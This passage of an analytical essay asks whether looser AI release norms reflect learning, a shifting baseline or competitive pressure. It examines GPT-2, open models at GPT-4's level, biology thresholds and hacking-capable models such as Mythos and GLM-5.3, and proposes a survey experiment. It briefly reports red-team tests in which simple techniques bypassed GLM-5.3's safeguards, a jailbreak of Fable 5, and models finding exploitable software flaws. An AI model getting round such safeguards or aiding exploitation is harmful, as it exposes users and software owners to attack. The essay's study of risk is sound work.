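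Some critics had told Lambert that nobody in AI ever predicted a true disaster. He answered with quotations, including Wiblin's, and argued that what matters is how the public and the federal government understand a warning. He is right that some people did predict disaster. But a careful statement does not become wrong when a government exaggerates it, as the headlines about GPT-2 had already shown.

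Lambert's better defence is that a flaw is only one step towards harm. His example is the Firefox flaw, found by Epoch AI's researchers with GLM-5.3, that could expose the files of someone who visited a malicious website. An attacker would still have to build the site, attract victims and profit from the files. Disinformation was similar, since writing it was never the main obstacle. The argument applies less well to the PHP flaw, because an attacker could attack the website directly, without waiting for a victim.

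#### What the head start does to the evidence

The weakest part of Lambert's argument is using GLM-5.3's release in August to judge what an open release of Mythos would have done in April. GLM-5.3 reached attackers after Glasswing's partners had spent 143 days finding and repairing flaws. An open Mythos in April would have reached attackers and defenders on the same day. Suppose a model of this strength could find 1,000 serious flaws in important software, and defenders repaired 600 of them before GLM-5.3 came out. Attackers would then have had 400 flaws to exploit with GLM-5.3, compared with all 1,000 with Mythos in April. Little damage in September would therefore be weak evidence of what would have happened in April.

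The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3 could change a reasonable person's belief a lot or only a little, depending on how much they think a head start helped defenders. Someone might start with a 50% probability that an open release of Mythos in April would have been a disaster. They might give the 39 days after GLM-5.3 a 95% chance of being quiet if it would not have been, and a 30% chance if it would have been and defenders had used no head start. The quiet weeks would then lower their probability of disaster to 24%. If they think the head start made quiet weeks 80% likely even in the disaster case, the probability falls only to 46%.

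How much credit the head start deserves for the quiet in September depends on how many flaws defenders fixed. Six months after Glasswing began, PHP, one of the most widely used pieces of software in the world, still contained a critical flaw that a leading model could find with a basic instruction. Either nobody in the programme had looked, or they had looked and missed it. This makes it harder to credit the head start, and so makes the quiet somewhat better evidence for Lambert's view. It also shows how much an attacker with a strong model could have found in April.

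Thirty-nine days is a short time for harm to become visible. As with GPT-2, attackers would need time to build tools around the model, and a victim may not discover a theft for months. By 17 October someone was attacking websites through the PHP flaw, but it is still unknown whether an open model contributed.

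## How to tell learning from a shifting baseline

It is hard to prove that people have forgotten what the past was like. Ecologists faced this problem after Pauly's idea spread beyond fisheries. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009) set two conditions for the diagnosis. Independent records must show that the environment changed, and the differences in what people perceive must fit those records. Suppose records show that a village lost half its sparrows in 20 years. If older residents report a large decline and younger ones report none, the younger residents' baseline has probably shifted. If the records show stable numbers, the same disagreement suggests only that older residents remember the past too fondly.

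Papworth and colleagues also separate two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what conditions were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through a change forget it and believe things were always as they are now. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020) describes a British bird survey that found mostly generational amnesia. A few participants showed personal amnesia, judging present bird numbers well but remembering no change. For house sparrows and tree pipits, older participants were more likely to judge the decline accurately and to support conservation, so a shifted baseline may also affect what people want done.

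The effect is common but not universal. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies, mostly of farmers, fishers and others who live off the land or sea. Older people had higher baselines in 55 (86%) of the 64 measures with a clear direction. The review counted directions regardless of statistical significance, so it is weak evidence of the effect's size. It also did not require studies to have independent records of the environment, so some of the 55 may meet only one of the two conditions. Another study, *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, found that people's experience had no significant effect on how abundant they thought various species were.

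### The equivalents for AI

For AI, a falling bird count corresponds to a rise in what anyone can do with freely available models. Fixed tests such as Epoch AI's index show this rise clearly, but harm from the models is much less well recorded. This matters because a more capable free model is only a possible cause of damage, whereas a loss of sparrows is the damage itself. People who worry less than they did in 2019 may therefore be right, even though capability has risen.

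One sign of a shifting baseline would be developers or commentators believing that their standard had stayed the same when a fixed measure showed that it had moved. This does not describe people who remember the old standard and reject it for stated reasons, as Clark does in his 2024 essay on GPT-2.

Generational amnesia would affect staff, officials and users who arrived after ChatGPT and take its successors as the normal starting point. Personal amnesia would affect people who made or watched the decisions of 2019 and now misremember them. One way to check is to read documents from the time, which settle most of the dispute between OpenAI and Brundage over why the company withheld GPT-2. Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* makes the same point about birds, quoting a member of Papworth's team who warned that memories "can be warped by time"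 and that nothing can replace independent monitoring.

Competition can also change release norms, so there are three explanations to separate, where ecologists usually have only two. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies show the conditions Vaughan found at NASA. They concede that the evidence so far, including the companies' revisions of their safety policies, also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They treat commercial pressure as one of the causes of normalisation, but it seems better to keep the two apart, because a company under pressure may know that its standard has dropped. Anthropic, for instance, gave competition as a reason when it dropped its promise to pause.

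### Five tests of the record

The table sets out what each explanation predicts. Real decisions often have several causes, so a case can match different columns on different tests.

| Test | Justified updating | Shifting baseline | Competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, new evidence | Evidence about that capability arrives before the release | Only time and newer models separate caution from release | A rival's release separates them |
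| Conditions | The developer meets conditions it stated earlier | Conditions are missing, vague or forgotten | The developer waives or rewrites them because of rivals |
| Bad news | It tightens practice, as quiet loosens it | It becomes part of what people expect | It tightens practice only if that costs little against rivals |
| Domain | The relaxation covers only what the evidence covers | The relaxation spreads to AI in general | The relaxation covers whatever rivals offer |
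| Timing | Changes follow test results and incidents | Changes are gradual and follow neither evidence nor rivals | Changes follow rivals' releases |

The ideal test case is a single model that people considered too risky at one date and acceptable at another, because its capability is the same both times and only their judgment has changed. If no relevant evidence arrived in between, but several stronger models did, those models probably moved the standard. The test can mislead if a developer keeps its evidence private. It also assumes that the model's ability stays fixed, but people can improve a model with further training once its weights are published. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. In Z.ai's tests, that training raised the score on ExploitBench from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anyone able to match the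 training could in principle have started from the GLM-5.2 weights Z.ai published in June, so a summer without incident was weak evidence about what people could turn that model into.

A developer that states its conditions beforehand can't choose criteria later to fit a decision it has already made. Barkett and colleagues warn that a staged release repeats NASA's mistake if each step goes ahead unless somebody proves harm. They want each step to require positive evidence of safety, and want the people with authority to halt a release to be independent of those who want to ship it. But a developer can easily pass the test of stating conditions beforehand by making them vague or undemanding. It can also fail the test for a good reason, if it learns something reassuring that it had not thought to list.

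The test of bad news follows from a rule of probability. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous. It expects an 80% chance of a quiet year, after which it would lower that estimate to 20%. An alarming year, which has a 20% chance, must then raise the estimate to 70% (0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%). A developer that relaxes after quiet years but would not tighten after an alarming one is therefore not learning from the evidence.

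The example also shows why it is a mistake to count how often a developer loosens or tightens its practice. A quiet result in the example is four times as likely as an alarming one, but it moves the estimate only a quarter as much. A developer that learns well may therefore make many small changes that loosen its practice and a few large ones that tighten it.

The domain test is whether the evidence concerns the same ability, users and form of access for which the developer is relaxing restrictions. Years of harmless text generation are weak evidence about hacking, and so is use of a filtered, hosted model as evidence about a download without filters. When AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones in hacking, it warned that its results allow no inference about other abilities. If critics define domains narrowly enough, no evidence will ever count for the next model, but some evidence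 does carry over. For example, a system that detects a banned user returning under a new name should work against both scammers and hackers.

To distinguish learning from the normalisation of risk, Barkett and colleagues suggest coding every revision of the companies' safety policies and comparing the dates with those of safety incidents and competitive events. If companies are normalising risk, the wording should become more permissive and the exceptions for competition more entrenched. Learning should instead lead to refined or stronger capability thresholds.

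Coincidence is a serious problem for this test. If important rival releases came at random, on average every three weeks, about half of all policy changes would fall within two weeks after one of them by chance alone (1 − e^(−14/21) ≈ 0.49). A rival's release can also be genuine evidence, because publishing a model adds less risk when an equivalent one is already free to download. The date alone is not enough to tell whether a company responded to that lower risk or to the loss of customers.

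### Applying the tests to four cases

| Test | GPT-2 | Open models at GPT-4's level | Biology thresholds | Hacking at Mythos's level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, new evidence | Yes | Some, from hosted use | Some, mostly about safeguards | On safeguards for hosted models, little for open ones |
| Conditions | None for release, only vague grounds for stopping | None that the publishers had accepted | Yes, with late changes | Stated by Anthropic, arguably met |
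| Bad news | Inconclusive | A leak came before wider release | It tightened practice | It tightened practice, briefly at Z.ai |
| Domain | Matches | Hosted use, then downloads | Mostly matches | Matches for hosted models only |
| Timing | Followed studies and copies | Followed developers' ability and strategy | Safeguards followed tests, exceptions followed rivals | Restriction followed tests, open release answered a rival |
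| Verdict | Mostly learning | Undecided on learning; new developers and strategy explain most | Learning, with competitive loosening | Learning in the restriction, competition in the open release |

#### GPT-2

GPT-2 is close to an ideal case for telling the two apart, because the model OpenAI published in November 2019 was the one it had withheld in February. By then OpenAI had the credibility surveys, nine months of monitoring for misuse and a better detector, which together justified somewhat less worry. Others had also published copies by then, which made further delay nearly useless and was a change in circumstances rather than standards.

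OpenAI does worst on the test of release conditions. By August it planned to release the full model unless something went wrong, which is the kind of default that Barkett and colleagues criticise. The test of how it responded to bad news is inconclusive. The study of extremist propaganda and the high credibility scores did not change OpenAI's plans, but neither was clearly serious enough to require a halt.

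Competition probably does not explain why OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI was not selling it, and withheld it for more than two months after others had published a comparable one. The best argument for a shifting baseline is that in November OpenAI compared the full model with the one it had released in August, rather than with what people could do in February. Still, OpenAI had learned enough by then that its decision can fairly be attributed mostly to learning. The evidence supported that decision, but it did not justify people later using GPT-2 to dismiss worries about far stronger models.

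#### Open models at GPT-4's level

After the 2023 open letter asked laboratories not to go beyond GPT-4, the public used that model for more than a year before anyone could download a comparable one, and no known catastrophe followed. People who were worried in 2023 had reason to worry less, but not to stop worrying, because this evidence comes from hosted use and applies only partly to weights that anyone can alter.

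The letter's condition was that independent experts audit safety protocols. Meta and DeepSeek had never accepted it, so they broke no promise by publishing. Meta's response to the LLaMA leak looks worse, because it then published a better model with fewer restrictions. In its defence, the leak showed that vetting applicants did not work, and a company can then either tighten access controls or drop them. Dropping them cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, which sold access.

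Strategy and the arrival of new developers therefore explain most of these releases. The developers decided separately, so whether learning also played a part depends on what each one found when it tested its own model for dangerous abilities. It is also unclear whether public opinion shifted. The releases do not show that anyone changed their mind, because most of the people who signed the letter did not publish the models. Someone would have to ask the signatories what they now think of a free GPT-4.

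#### Biology thresholds

The safety frameworks give the clearest sign of learning from bad news. In 2025, before anyone had reported an attack, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent because they could not rule out a danger. A shifting baseline would have led them to treat each small gain over the previous model as normal.

The companies wrote their conditions in advance, but Anthropic narrowed one of them just before it first applied. The clauses that let companies relax their safeguards in response to rivals cite no finding about biology, so competition explains them better than learning does. A company can learn about a danger and also prepare an excuse for ignoring it, so both explanations can be true.

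Holding capability fixed is difficult because each model that raised the question was stronger than the last. The closest case is gpt-oss, which OpenAI compared with a fixed threshold as well as with other models. For the models that may have crossed the threshold, release depended on safeguards, not on a lower estimate of the danger. There is too little evidence to show whether those safeguards work. Very few people try to make biological weapons, so several years without an incident would be likely even if the safeguards were poor.

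#### Hacking at Mythos's level

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is strong evidence against a general drift towards carelessness. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the decision to the large increase in capabilities. The newsletter Hybrid Horizons reports that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. If so, however, Anthropic could also lift it without meeting any requirement in the policy.

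Anthropic did name a condition for wide release, though. Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* quotes the company as saying it would need safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough. Fable 5, its first public model of this class, came with the kind of safeguard it had described, but a jailbreak soon led the US government to intervene. Anthropic also judged for itself whether it had met the condition, so the record supports saying only that the condition was arguably met.

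OpenAI also reacted to bad news. In August it cited the break-in at Hugging Face and the early test results for Astra, rather than a rival's release, as its reasons for strengthening its controls.

Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 looks different. In the model card, Z.ai acknowledged that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". It delayed the release by two weeks, which was some response to the bad news, and then published the weights. Baptista and Chen report that it presented the launch as a challenge to the restricted access to Mythos. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. That is a serious argument about benefits, but it is not evidence that the danger had decreased since April.

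Two developments in the meantime might have supported Z.ai. First, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 to the public without a catastrophe. Ho notes that sceptics cited this as evidence against the alarm over Mythos, since the two models did about equally well on several hacking tests. But GPT-5.5 was a hosted model and worse at building attacks, so the argument fails the domain test when applied to a freely downloadable model. Second, defenders had used their head start. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws. Each repaired flaw lowered the risk of a later release, although the events of October showed that important flaws remained.

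Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested whether Z.ai's safeguards still worked after the release. Simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was partly testing its own product, so these figures are somewhat less trustworthy. Still, one would expect safeguards to be easier to bypass on an open-weight model.

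It is too early to say whether opinion about this level of hacking ability has shifted. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 99 days on 5 December, and nobody knows how many attackers have used them. People who agree on every event of October could also judge those events differently because they had different expectations. Lambert said an open Mythos would have been "fine", but later wrote that the word suits readers who already expected difficulties from AI and understates the trouble for those who had not expected a turbulent period.

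### Judging a fixed ability over time

In the sixth test, researchers would describe what a model can do without giving its name or date, and ask people to judge it against an older standard. If people are learning, their judgements should change with the evidence about that ability. If their baseline has shifted, an unchanged ability should seem less alarming because stronger models are now common. If they are responding to competitive pressure, they should still find the ability dangerous but accept its release. The results can be misleading if participants recognise the model, or if the wording of the older standard itself frightens or reassures them.

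#### What existing studies measure

The nearest existing work is about the quality of models' answers rather than their danger. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and can reject both as bad. The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024 and cover pairs of models that had not changed. The share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

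Chen and colleagues found versions of both effects that ecologists look for. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. Voters' preference between the two models hardly changed in 2024, so it was their absolute standard that rose. The researchers identified voters by network address, which more than one person can share, and they could not hold the exact questions fixed, though controlling for the questions' difficulty made little difference.

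If judgements of danger work in the same way, an unchanged model should seem less dangerous each year as people get used to stronger ones. People might rate Mythos as more dangerous than GPT-2 in every survey but still grow more willing to release both. The voting data cannot confirm this prediction.

Survey results count against the idea that everybody has simply grown used to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that concern about risks appears to have increased in the few public surveys that repeated their questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026 its panel expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected nine months earlier. But respondents are judging AI as it stands at the time, and AI changes between surveys, so someone can become more worried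 about AI in general while becoming less worried about a free copy of GPT-4.

Opinions can also shift without any change in AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a public lecture at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9% during the event. Attendees are not typical of the public, but the result shows that a single survey wave may partly measure what its respondents heard that week.

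#### A feasible study

None of these studies asked people to judge one fixed, dangerous ability against an older standard, but a survey company could run such an experiment in a few weeks. It would recruit 1,600 adults and assign them at random to four groups of 400. Each group would read a different introduction:

- no background at all
- what software could do for the public in early 2019, with the worries and the objections that people published then
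- what anyone can download today
- what researchers have since found out about harm from each kind of ability

Everyone would then judge the same eight descriptions, based on real test results. One might use GPT-2's 2019 result and describe a program whose news stories 72% of readers find credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones. Another might use Mythos Preview's result and describe a program that completes a 32-step break-in on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. For each, participants would rate the danger from 0 to 10 and choose who should get access: anyone by download, anyone through a monitored website, selected organisations or nobody.

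Some descriptions would include an extra sentence, assigned at random. In one version, a rival is about to publish an equivalent program for download. In the other, a rival is about to win the developer's customers with a well-guarded hosted product. Only the first situation lowers the marginal risk of a release, so if the second also makes people more willing to publish, they are responding to competition.

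| Explanation | Result that would count for it |
|---|---|
| Justified updating | People without background answer like those who read about harm, and that reading lowers concern about some abilities and raises it about others |
| Shifting baseline | People without background answer like those who read about today's downloads, and are clearly more permissive than those who read about 2019 |
| Competitive pressure | Danger ratings stay the same, but more people approve a release when only customers are at stake |

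The introduction about 2019 is the hardest part to write. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) gives some reason to think it could work. Participants who talked with a model built on texts from around 1930 rated the people of that time less positively afterwards, while their view of people today did not change. But historical texts record what people expressed in public, which can differ from how they behaved. The public record of 2019 has a similar problem, because headlines expressed more alarm than most researchers felt. The introduction should therefore include the views of the academics who thought OpenAI was exaggerating, or it will restore a standard that few people held.

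A second sample of 200 people who work in AI, half of whom entered the field before 2020 and half after 2022, would test for generational amnesia. If the newcomers were more permissive about the same descriptions and also underestimated how much free models had improved since 2019, they would meet both of Papworth's conditions. Many specialists would recognise the models, so the researchers would have to ask participants whether they did and analyse the answers of those who said yes separately.

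Asking the same people again a year later would test for personal drift, but they may use the scale differently the second time for reasons unrelated to AI. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) handled a similar problem by having participants rate one control idea twice and subtracting the change. Chen and colleagues likewise removed most of the drift in their data by using unchanged models as a reference. Here, subtracting the drift in judgements of other AI models would remove the effect under study. The control items should instead be dangers unrelated to AI, such as the sale of powerful fireworks to the public.

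With 400 people in each group, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points, such as 50% of one group and 60% of another approving a free download. The comparison between older and newer AI staff would have only 100 people on each side, so it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. Even if the main groups gave identical answers, the true difference could still be up to about seven points in either direction, so the study could rule out a large shift in the baseline but not a small one.
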